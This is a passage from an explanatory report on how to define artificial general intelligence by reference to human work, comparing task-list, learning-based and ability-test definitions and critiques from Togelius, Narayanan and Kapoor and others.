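Whether a definition of AGI can require all human work depends on whether task complexity has a maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in ten is more complex than level 10, one in a hundred is more complex than level 100, and so on. Machines that reach level 100 can do 99% of tasks, and machines that reach level 1,000 can do 99.9%. Without a maximum, machines never reach 100%, so none would ever count as AGI under a definition that required all work. If the most complex human task is at level 1,000, machines that reach that level can do every task.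 They can also do any work people invent later, because it cannot be more complex than the maximum. A drafter who believes there is a maximum can therefore cover future work without knowing what it will be.

There is a good argument that what any one person can do has a maximum, because a brain performs a finite number of operations a second and a career lasts a few decades. Whether there is a maximum for people working together is less clear. Nobody in 1800 could have designed an airliner, and nobody could do so alone today, but thousands of engineers can because they divide up the work and build on what earlier engineers learned. Each engineer's part must still be something one person can understand, however, so a machine that could do every part, including the coordination, could design the airliner. This makes a maximum seem more likely than not, at least if "task" means what one person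 contributes, but it doesn't establish how close machines are to that maximum.

### Impossible to meet, or met by a calculator

Defining AGI by "all work" can make the definition vacuous, either because no possible evidence could show that a system meets it or because almost any machine does.

This definition can be impossible to meet because failing at a single task disqualifies an AI. An AI that could do everything except tune pianos would not qualify, even if it had changed the world. If new tasks keep appearing just beyond what machines can do, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, there will always be one that disqualifies AI.

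A definition that requires all work is also hard to test. If an AI can do all 10,000 tasks on a list, but judges have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly failing it on each task, its chance of passing every test is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.005%. Judges of real work are probably much less reliable, since GDPval's experts often disagreed. Nobody can test an AI on work that does not exist yet, so if "all work" includes the work of 2060, a perfect score in 2030 would not show that an AI meets the definition.

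The opposite failure comes from counting work that only machines do. Eight billion people doing one sum a second would perform 8 × 10^9 operations a second, which is eight trillionths of Restrepo's estimate for the world's computers. If every operation counted as work, nearly all work would be arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do. The calculator would then pass a test that required 99.9% of work, though not one that required all of it. A drafter who relaxes "all" to deal with the piano tuner must therefore also define carefully what counts as a task.

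### Only what a human could do

The obvious remedy for the calculator problem is to count only tasks that a human could do. This works only if a task is a whole piece of work that somebody wants, such as a weather forecast, and if repeating it a billion times does not make it count a billion times. That rules out a modern forecast, because no human workforce could finish the sums in time. If each sum were a task, they would all count, because a person could do any one of them.

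"Could do" also needs limits on time and tools. A person could carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time and paper, and could "do" anything a computer does by pressing a key on one. A workable definition might count whatever a trained person or team could finish in a reasonable time without AI.

Gubrud's wording handles arithmetic differently. Calculators can add up a column of figures, so a human intelligence is not needed for addition, and addition does not count. The work of 1800 that tractors now do does not count either, for the same reason. But whether a human intelligence is "otherwise needed" depends on what else could do the work. If last year's AI can do everything except cut hair, a human intelligence is needed only for haircuts, and this year's AI would qualify by learning to cut hair, even if it could do nothing else. The definition therefore has to compare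 the AI with a world that has no AI at all.

### Leaving out human-reserved work

Law or custom reserves some work for people. Without an exception for such work, a law requiring human jurors would keep any machine from meeting the definition of AGI. The HLMI and FAOL questions exclude only the aspects of a task in which being human is an advantage. A machine must still weigh the evidence as well as a juror would, even if it isn't eligible to serve on a jury. Where the law requires an accountant's signature, the test excludes only the signature.

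Restrepo instead deals with human-reserved work through the amount of compute needed to replace the human. A therapist's human touch may be impossible to copy, but enough compute might make up for it. Restrepo imagines an AI that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. Some might not, in which case the therapist's α would be high but finite. The approach is less convincing for jury service. No amount of compute makes a machine eligible to serve, so the α for jury service would stay infinite until the law changed.

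An exception can also be too generous. If customers keep going to human plumbers, an AI company could say that they prefer people when the real reason is that its robots leave leaks. One check is to hide who did the work, as GDPval's blind comparisons do. If customers are satisfied with a repair until they learn that a robot did it, they object to the robot rather than the repair. This check is harder to apply to a massage or a conversation with a priest, where the customer is paying for another person's presence. A drafter would probably have to list exceptions of that kind in advance.

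### Almost all

The last fix is to require only "almost all" work. This solves the piano tuner problem and allows for occasional mistakes by the judges. It also removes the need for a maximum complexity, since in the example above machines can do 99% of tasks at level 100 whether or not human work has an upper limit. Gubrud's "essentially any" and Zhang and colleagues' "almost every" already allow for some exceptions.

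However, a threshold below 100% loses the main advantage of "all work", because the weights matter again. Suppose an AI can do everything except one kind of work, which accounted for 1% of pay in the base year. Assume also that buyers respond to prices with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. If the cost of everything the AI does falls to a hundredth of its old level relative to the remaining work, that work grows from 1% of spending to 9%. At a ten-thousandth, it grows to half. The same AI would then do 99% of the work by the old weights but 50% by the new ones, so the drafter must again choose between a base-year basket and the current one.

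Simply counting tasks would avoid the need for prices, but the result would depend on how finely someone had divided the work. If someone split piano tuning into 200 tasks, it could count as a significant part of the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition combines several of these repairs. Its 90% threshold applies within each occupation, so an AI can't make up for failure at law with success at accounting. It allows an AI to fail some tasks and to be somewhat expensive, and both meeting the definition and failing it are clearly possible. But it still requires every mainly non-physical occupation, so failure in one could keep an AI from qualifying. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 without specifying whether the tasks are those of 2025 or those people perform when the panel decides. If enough new work appeared in the meantime, an AI could qualify on the first reading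 and fail on the second.

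## Define AGI by the ability to learn new work

People keep up with changing work because they can learn it. When simple tax returns became cheap in the earlier example, human preparers could move on to giving advice. Orville Wright sold bicycles before he designed aeroplanes. A drafter could therefore define AGI as a system that can learn new work about as well as people can, whatever jobs exist at the time.

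This definition needs no base year because it doesn't mention particular jobs. Baumol's effect can't move the threshold either, since a task's price doesn't affect whether a system could learn it. The definition also excludes the five decades of narrow technology that caused problems for a base-year list, since nobody could teach accounting software to read medical scans.

Learning has been part of what AGI means almost from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2007 book in which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin required AGI to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

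### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a judge that it is human, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. The Foresight Institute reproduces his 22 sample jobs, which include roofer's helper, geographer, dishwasher, paralegal, and marriage and family counselor. He took them from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008).

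Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that they could never automate all of those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too. But no single human does all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) called the employment test even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

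By itself, the employment test is another job-based definition, which counts a dishwasher's job and a geographer's equally and uses a list that goes out of date. Engineers could also pass it by writing 1,500 separate programs. Nilsson argued against that approach and called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can do (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). These systems would start with a minimal but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

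When job number 1,501 appears, engineers who had written one program per job would have to write another, while an educable system would only need a teacher. Adams and colleagues give the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have required significant reprogramming, which they compare to brain surgery on a person before every new sort of task. They adopted Nilsson's goal and required that new tasks need no reprogramming.

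Nilsson (2010) recalls a way to test for this, a challenge he set in 1996 to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. The people there could give it any task they might reasonably expect of a robot with its sensors and limbs. The robot had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. He thought its builders could not anticipate every task, so the robot would have to learn some of them. This challenge comes closer to a definition based on learning than the employment test does. It also handles physical work sensibly, since a robot without arms would not fail for being unable to carry boxes.

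Nilsson knew that jobs change, but he wrote about this mainly as a question of unemployment. In *Artificial intelligence, employment, and income* (Nilsson, 1984), he rejected the view that AI would at worst shift the types of jobs without reducing their number, because he thought it underestimated what AI could do. The 2010 book mentions that automation may create new tasks at which people have an advantage. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, he expected new jobs to appear but thought machines could also do many of them.

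Nilsson doesn't seem to have settled which jobs the employment test should cover. The book describes human-level AI as requiring, at a minimum, that we know how to build machines that do "what we now pay humans to do", and "now" fixes the list of jobs at the time of writing. The essay refers to any task a human can perform, without specifying a date. The choice would matter less for an educable system, because it could learn the later jobs too. But Nilsson recommended educable systems as a way to build human-level AI, and his 2008 slides present educating simple programs as only one of six approaches that researchers had tried. Making learning part of the definition therefore goes further than he did.

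### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet went that far in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the situations the system must handle differ from those it learned on. A system's intelligence is its average score over the tasks in the range.

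Suppose two systems learn to handle a new type of insurance claim. They reach the same standard on equally unfamiliar claims, so the numerator is 1 for both. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and scores 1/(10 + 10), or 1/20, while the other needs 990 and scores 1/(10 + 990), or 1/1,000. By this measure, the first is fifty times as intelligent, even though both handle the claims equally well.

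Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can make a machine good at almost any task they know about in advance, given enough data or hand-written rules. Its performance on that task then shows little about how it would cope with one they had not foreseen. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, therefore rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and prefers one based on acquiring new skills efficiently.

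Chollet's formula is hard to apply because it defines its terms using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would produce certain results, and no general method exists for finding those lengths. His ARC puzzles avoid this problem by giving every test-taker only a few examples of each new puzzle. This holds experience roughly constant, but the puzzles are very different from anybody's job.

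Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes AGI in terms much closer to work, as an AI that someone could give seed capital and tell to found a company. Nobody can give a founder a complete list of tasks, because a founder has to find out what customers want, learn whatever skills the product turns out to need, and change the plan when it fails. An AI that could do this would keep up with new work and also create some of it.

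However, founding a company has serious problems as a test. Most people have never done it, so the standard is higher than ordinary human ability. Luck also plays a large part. If one human founder in ten succeeded, an equally good AI would have a 35% chance of failing with all of its first ten companies. The result would also depend on the law, since an AI that can't legally sign a lease or open a bank account needs a person to do it.

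### Two definitions that leave out work

Other researchers define AGI by the mental abilities that people use to learn and do their jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The definition has ten domains, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain contributes up to 10% to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

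Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly decline to measure "specialized economically valuable know-how" and do not present the score as a direct predictor of automation. They point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They think it could arrive before or after AGI.

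GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has recently learned. Some of the sample questions resemble tasks from the first week of an office job. One requires the AI to remember the name of a person it met yesterday, and another to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. In August 2026 the project's page still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though much stronger models had appeared.

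An AI that scored zero for memory storage and full marks in the other nine domains would still score 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The profile is essential for a definition based on learning, because a new employee who forgot each day's training overnight would be of little use to most employers, however well they did on the rest of the test.

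Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different set of ten faculties and make learning one of them. They divide it into six kinds, including learning by watching others, by practice and from the consequences of one's actions. They note that many current systems learn only during training or from material in their current context, and think AI should be able to keep learning and retain what it learns. They would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions. They also want the tasks kept private so that developers can't train on them.

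The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample a system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't set a single score as the threshold for AGI. They expect a system above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations, and consider one at the 99th percentile in all ten able to match almost anyone in the sample. They also say that the available tests have large gaps for some faculties, including learning. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to help build the missing tests.

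### The new-hire test

Employers already test whether someone can learn a job. They hire a qualified person, provide training, correct early mistakes and decide after a few months whether the work is good enough. Someone defining AGI could use the same test, giving an AI the same training materials, time and feedback and judging its work by the same standard. A system would count as AGI if it passed in most or nearly all jobs.

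Ng (2026) proposes something similar, called the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work that the AI or a skilled professional does through an ordinary computer with internet access and video calls. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Test-takers don't know the job in advance, so developers can't prepare an AI specifically for it.

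Suppose an insurer creates a new job assessing hail damage to solar roofs. A new assessor gets a 300-page manual, two weeks of training and a supervisor who corrects the first 50 claims. After three months, the insurer expects no more than one serious mistake in 40 claims. An AI that reached that standard with the same help would pass. An AI that needed 50,000 corrected claims would fail, even if it eventually became more accurate than any human assessor, because a new job doesn't have that many past claims to learn from.

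As in Nilsson's office challenge, developers would not be allowed to reprogram the AI during the trial. The limit on feedback would have to apply to all copies of the AI together. Otherwise, a thousand copies could each have 50 claims corrected and pool what they learned. The AI should get no more of the supervisor's time than a person would, even if it can read the manual in a few seconds.

"Qualified" also needs a definition. A hospital does not teach new nurses anatomy, so an AI could also start the job with whatever it had learned beforehand. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, describes career stages from entry level through journeyman and full performance to expert. The new-hire test described here sets its standard at entry level for each occupation, while Ng's skilled professional is somewhere above that. No one person could meet either standard in every occupation.

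Testers could sample occupations at random instead of testing every one. An AI that could learn only 90% of occupations would have about a 4% chance of passing in all 30 occupations drawn at random. Thirty trials would be expensive, but they would cost far less than trials in all 867 occupations in the US classification.

The sample of jobs must include work that machines already do. Otherwise the test would shrink to the jobs people still had, as measures based on people's remaining work do. For jobs with no human recruits left, the testers would have to train some people just for the comparison. If the threshold were "most jobs", they would also have to decide how much each job counts. Defining AGI by learning therefore still requires a list of jobs from which to draw the sample, but a somewhat outdated list does less harm there than in a definition that consists of the list.

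### Whether ability scores predict work

A high score on cognitive tests of memory and reasoning may not mean that a machine can do a job, so a drafter who finds these trials too expensive may not be able to rely on those tests alone. Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, calls the mainstream approach to testing human abilities "fundamentally mismatched" with deciding whether AI can replace people. Psychologists developed it to find out how people differ and to predict how well each will learn or perform. Davis similarly warns that tests designed to tell humans apart can give misleading results when researchers use them on AI.

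But such tests can leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. An accountancy exam doesn't test whether the candidate can tell when a client is joking, because an examiner can assume that a person can. Nobody can safely assume that a machine that passes the exam also has these untested abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this objection by testing many abilities that seem simple for humans, and they don't claim to predict automation. Burnell and colleagues accept much of the rest. They see good theoretical reasons to link each faculty to practical performance. For example, a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate those links, and they want developers to test AI on actual workflows as well.

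Ability scores are therefore more useful for ruling systems out than for confirming that they are AGI. A very low learning score would be a good reason to expect a system to fail the new-hire test, and could help explain the failure. A high score would justify running the test but could not replace it.

### When the system already knows the job

An employer might reasonably not care how fast an AI learns. An AI that has absorbed every nursing textbook and can do a nurse's paperwork on its first day doesn't need training. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge against it, because priors are in the denominator. That would be an odd way to choose an employee, though it makes sense for comparing how efficiently two systems learn.

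The new-hire test avoids this problem by fixing how much help the AI gets and measuring only the quality of its work. An AI that knows more at the start has an advantage, as a person would. But if its developers had already trained it in every existing job, an AI could pass without learning much, and it would stop passing when the work changed.

A critic could answer that developers would just retrain the AI. If they released a new version every few months, employers might never notice that it couldn't learn by itself. That could work well for common jobs, which produce plenty of examples. But new work starts with few workers and few records, so somebody has to do it before there is much to train on. If only people could do that, they would keep their advantage in new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model. The critic is also describing what a developer and an AI can do together,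 since the developer's staff do part of the learning.

The new-hire test should therefore include some work that did not exist when the developers finished training the AI. If no suitable occupation has appeared since then, the testers could invent a company with its own products, forms and procedures. This would make the test partly artificial, but much of the training at real companies is artificial too.

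### Whether tests of ability go out of date

Cognitive tests come from a particular time too. The sample questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition include naming the president of the United States and finding typing mistakes in English. One of their measures of mental speed is how quickly the AI can move a mouse pointer, which nobody would have tested in 1925. What counts as a well-educated adult also changes as schools change. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo says that human and AI capabilities "co-evolve", so the humans in the comparison may change too. If people stop doing mental arithmetic because AI does it for them, a machine could overtake the average adult at arithmetic without improving.

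Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they specify tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. Changing the president's name is harmless because the question still measures general knowledge, but replacing the mouse with whatever people use in 2060 is more like changing the test. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list of faculties, partly because AI already has some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving its surroundings by laser. Adding such abilities to the requirements for AGI would move the threshold, and comparing AI with people would no longer make sense for that part of the test.

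Abilities seem to last longer than occupations. Telephone operators in 1920 had to remember instructions and learn from correction, as cybersecurity analysts do now, though the two jobs have few tasks in common. A definition could compare AI with people from a stated year to keep the standard from changing, but testers would then need reliable records of how those people performed.

The new-hire test is more likely to change over time, because both the training and the standards depend on current employers. If all assessors use AI assistants in 2045, the insurer may expect one mistake in 400 claims instead of one in 40. An AI that would have passed in 2026 could then fail, even though it learns just as well. The testers could prevent this by training people without AI for the comparison, but they would then be comparing the AI with employees whom no insurer would hire.

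## Give up a threshold based on work

Every definition so far depends on a decision that may look arbitrary in a few decades, such as which year's task list to use or what training the people compared with the machine should have. Some researchers would stop looking for a better definition. They think anyone who cares how AI affects work should describe particular abilities and effects without using the term AGI.

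### Work that people invent in response to machines

Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, attacks the Charter definition directly. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. That work stops being so valuable, and people mostly stop doing it.
3. They find other valuable work, as they did after earlier waves of machines.
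4. They invent this work in response to the technology, so it seems "preposterous" to claim that the technology would be better at it.
5. The definition therefore describes a technology only in relation to a particular time and culture.

The third step comes from history. A farmer 1,000 years ago could not have imagined that hardly anyone would farm today, or that people would work as rheumatologists and financial controllers instead.

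Togelius illustrates the last step by imagining taking a language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It couldn't milk cows, harvest wheat, build a boat or fight. It could give advice, but an economy in which most people are busy with the harvest can support only a few advisers. People would have to develop the whole economy before they could make good use of the model, and that would take generations. Language models happen to be good at work that became valuable fairly recently.

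In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) tries to write the most defensible economic definition he can. It requires a system to do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks, with very little instruction, at a speed, cost and quality competitive with an average professional's. He then rejects it too, because machines have already taken over work such as typesetting and the copying of manuscripts by monks. He says that, taken literally, the definition means that "we have reached AGI several times in the history of civilization".

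He considers two ways to fix the definition. Someone could date the list of tasks to January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else the following year. Or the definition could require a system to do today's tasks and all those that become important later, but nobody could test that without waiting decades to learn what those later tasks were.

### A milestone without sudden effects

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil article, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of capability has special significance and businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. A company that declared it had built AGI would give employers and governments no reason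 to act differently.

People who expect advanced AI to spread slowly usually compare it to electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, but this did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, with workers trained and hired in new ways, according to Narayanan (2026) in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly, along with five other claims. If adoption turned out to be fast, a declaration of AGI could matter to employers after all.

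Narayanan and Kapoor also call it a "category error" to test whether an AI in a lab outperforms people at their jobs. In their view, the Charter definition describes the state of the world instead of a property of the AI. For example, they say no AI can replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people.

This example shows that adoption depends on permission, but feasibility doesn't have to. Testers could give an AI and a human researcher the same permissions and staff to carry out their instructions, then compare the results. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better practical point when they say that no lab can convincingly reproduce the complexity of real workplaces. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out much of that complexity.

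In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. He agrees with one reading of the claim that AGI is already here, because he thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving. The obstacles are reliability, regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, and a new model would not remove them.

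### From rowing to steering

Narayanan expects people's work to shift towards directing and checking AI. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, but coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI cut the coding in a 99-hour project from 33 hours to none, the other 66 would remain, and engineers would finish only one and a half times as many projects. Narayanan thinks those 66 hours may even grow, since more code means more decisions and more testing. He compares the change to ships getting engines, after which crews stopped rowing and took on specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

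Narayanan and Kapoor had already predicted in their original 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 447*, similarly predicts that people will monitor and verify what AI agents do, and make things that customers value because a human made them.

Some evidence suggests that checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave one model nearly three times the score that people did. But Narayanan's forecast is partly a recommendation. He considers a future in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", however well the AI behaves, and wants policy to prevent it. If people kept the steering jobs because a law reserved them for humans, that would not show that AI was unable to steer.

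His framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. Even then, he doesn't expect sudden mass unemployment. New medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

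They also want early warning of self-improvement, which requires a threshold for what counts as self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan describes a weak version, in which a model suggests many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work. In a strong version, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it. Drafting a threshold for self-improvement could be as difficult as defining AGI.

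### Better at a job without doing it

Togelius assumes that people mostly stop doing whatever machines do better. But if computing power is scarce, people might keep some jobs that computers could do, as they do in Restrepo's model. A server might write insurance letters ten times as fast as a person, but as long as its owner can earn more by using it to analyse drug trials, people will still write the letters.

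In this case the AI outperforms people at letter-writing, yet the work keeps its value and people keep doing it. If servers became so plentiful that some had no more valuable use, the AI would write the letters too, and the outcome would be closer to what Togelius expects.

Translation may be a real example. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, but the number of people working as translators has stayed roughly stable. This is only weak evidence against Togelius, since "almost as good" isn't better, but it does show that employment can stay stable when a machine is almost as good as the workers.

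In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes the same assumption as Togelius but reaches the opposite conclusion. theahura supposes that AI can do everything better than people, and that AI ends up with any job it does better. It then takes all the existing jobs and any new ones that appear, which leaves people with no work to move on to, whereas Togelius expects them always to find new work. Neither allows for an AI that is better at nearly everything while most people still have jobs.

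### Whether new work will always need people

Togelius also extends a pattern in past machines to every possible technology. A tractor could do a farmhand's job, but it couldn't learn the factory job the farmhand took next. People who lost work to machines could therefore find other work that the machines couldn't do, but looking for such work doesn't guarantee that it exists. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly notes that brainwork took over when machines replaced muscle, and asks what people will do when machines replace brains too.

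In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor and three forecasters who expect much faster progress agree that "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and generalise at least as well as the best humans, would "necessarily be better than humans at shifting to new tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to build it soon, and doubt that a lab could do so without long experience of the real world. But if such a system is possible, Togelius is wrong to call it preposterous that a technology could be better than people are at the work they invent in response to it. To judge whether anyone will build one, we have to study AI rather than the history of tractors.

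His claim that we have already reached AGI several times is also too strong. Printing presses and spellcheckers each took over a small part of the non-physical work of their day, and no single machine ever did 90% of it. Together, machines have taken over most of the work of earlier centuries, but much of that work was physical, which his own version of the definition excludes.

He also dismisses dated lists too quickly. A list of tasks from January 2025 would mean the same thing in 2026 unless somebody updated it.

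The time-travel example is better, but it doesn't fully support Togelius's point. A modern lawyer would also be of little use to a medieval village at first but could learn to milk a cow, whereas the language model never could. As Togelius says, the value of the model's abilities depends on the surrounding economy, but its inability to learn farm work is a limitation of the model itself.

Togelius is still right that what the Charter's wording covers depends on when it is applied, and that nobody can test a machine on work that does not exist yet. People have also been bad at predicting new occupations, which is a good reason to distrust confident lists of what work will be left for humans.

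Togelius still uses a definition himself. In a review of his book on AGI, Amore quotes him as using the term for systems "significantly more generally capable" than anything we call AI today. That is convenient for a book, but because the definition depends on what we call AI today, it goes out of date just as the economic definition does.

### What people would lose

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" used to be more helpful. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between these ideas hardly mattered when AGI was far off, but they matter now because AI is good at some things and bad at others, so it can meet one definition long before another.

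Losing the threshold would probably hurt forecasters most. In a November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo stated their disagreement as probabilities and dates (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Forecasters could predict narrower events instead, as Erdil does when he predicts that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But a 20-year-old couldn't learn from any collection of such predictions whether employers will still need people in 2045.

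Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a broad comparison between AI and human workers. In the joint statement, they predict that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Checking that prediction will require comparing AI with people at their jobs, but not setting a single threshold for AGI.

Contracts can do without the term more easily. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, a personal newsletter, the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Nobody can dispute when that date arrives, but it stays the same whether AI can do all office work by 2029 or has barely improved.

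Whether a law needs a threshold based on work depends on the law's purpose. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls the dream of AGI "meaningless" because AI's abilities are so uneven, and warns that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. A law that required companies to test for those capabilities would not need to mention paid work. The policies in the joint statement, which include independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems, don't need an AGI threshold either. But a government that wanted to start paying every adult an income before AI displaced most workers would need some estimate of how much work AI could do. Unemployment figures would change too late, and a test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't measure how many jobs AI could take over.

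### What to track instead

Togelius wants anyone tempted to write "AGI" to say which capabilities they mean and which parts of life those would affect. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper against treating AGI as the field's "north star," recommends that researchers be similarly specific about their goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more detailed programme. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches a kind of evidence to each stage of a technology's spread. Benchmarks measure what models can do, and "uplift studies" measure how much products help the people who use them. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show whether whole industries have adapted. The results can differ greatly from one stage to the next. According to the slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours involved it.

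Narayanan's team also measures reliability separately from accuracy. An AI that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same tasks, so an employer could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, and then it would be useless for working alone. Among models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A job-based definition could include reliability, since employers also expect it of people.

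Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular domains, though they stress that capability alone might not be enough. This replaces one threshold with many smaller ones, and each has to change with its field. If lawyers came to spend most of their time checking AI's drafts by 2040, a 2025 test of drafting contracts would be a poor guide to whether AI could do their job.

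## Does mastery of today's work carry over to new work?

Suppose an AI can do everything people did for pay in 2025. If that mastery carries over to the jobs that appear by 2045, a list from 2025 is a good proxy for all human work, and nobody needs to update it or test learning separately. If it doesn't, passing the test only shows that the AI can do the old work. Whoever drafts the definition would then have to use the current basket, add a test of learning or give up on the threshold. The five positions differ partly because their defenders disagree about whether mastery will carry over.

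Mazeika and colleagues, who built the Remote Labor Index, expect mastery to carry over. They point out that electronic calculators took over the work of human calculators, people whose job was arithmetic. When those people retrained, the machines could not do their new jobs, because people have general cognitive skills that calculators lack. Today's AI already has some of those skills. An AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many more, and could automate new jobs as they arose.

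### What "without overfitting" assumes

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, and then does badly on examples it hasn't seen. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assume that AI would master today's jobs through skills it could use elsewhere, rather than through detailed knowledge of those jobs. Counting every failure at a new job as proof of overfitting would make their argument true by definition. A meaningful test needs a separate check for overfitting, such as holding back some of today's projects. The argument would then be false if an AI did well on held-back projects from all of today's jobs but did clearly worse than people on jobs that appeared later.

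The Remote Labor Index has a check of this kind, since 230 of its 240 projects are private, but that may not be enough. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a newer kind of overfitting, in which the hidden test resembles public examples so closely that a model can prepare for it without seeing it. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues cannot tell how much this familiarity helped. An AI could similarly prepare for private freelance projects by training on thousands of similar ones, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a job unlike any of them.

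### New questions on familiar subjects

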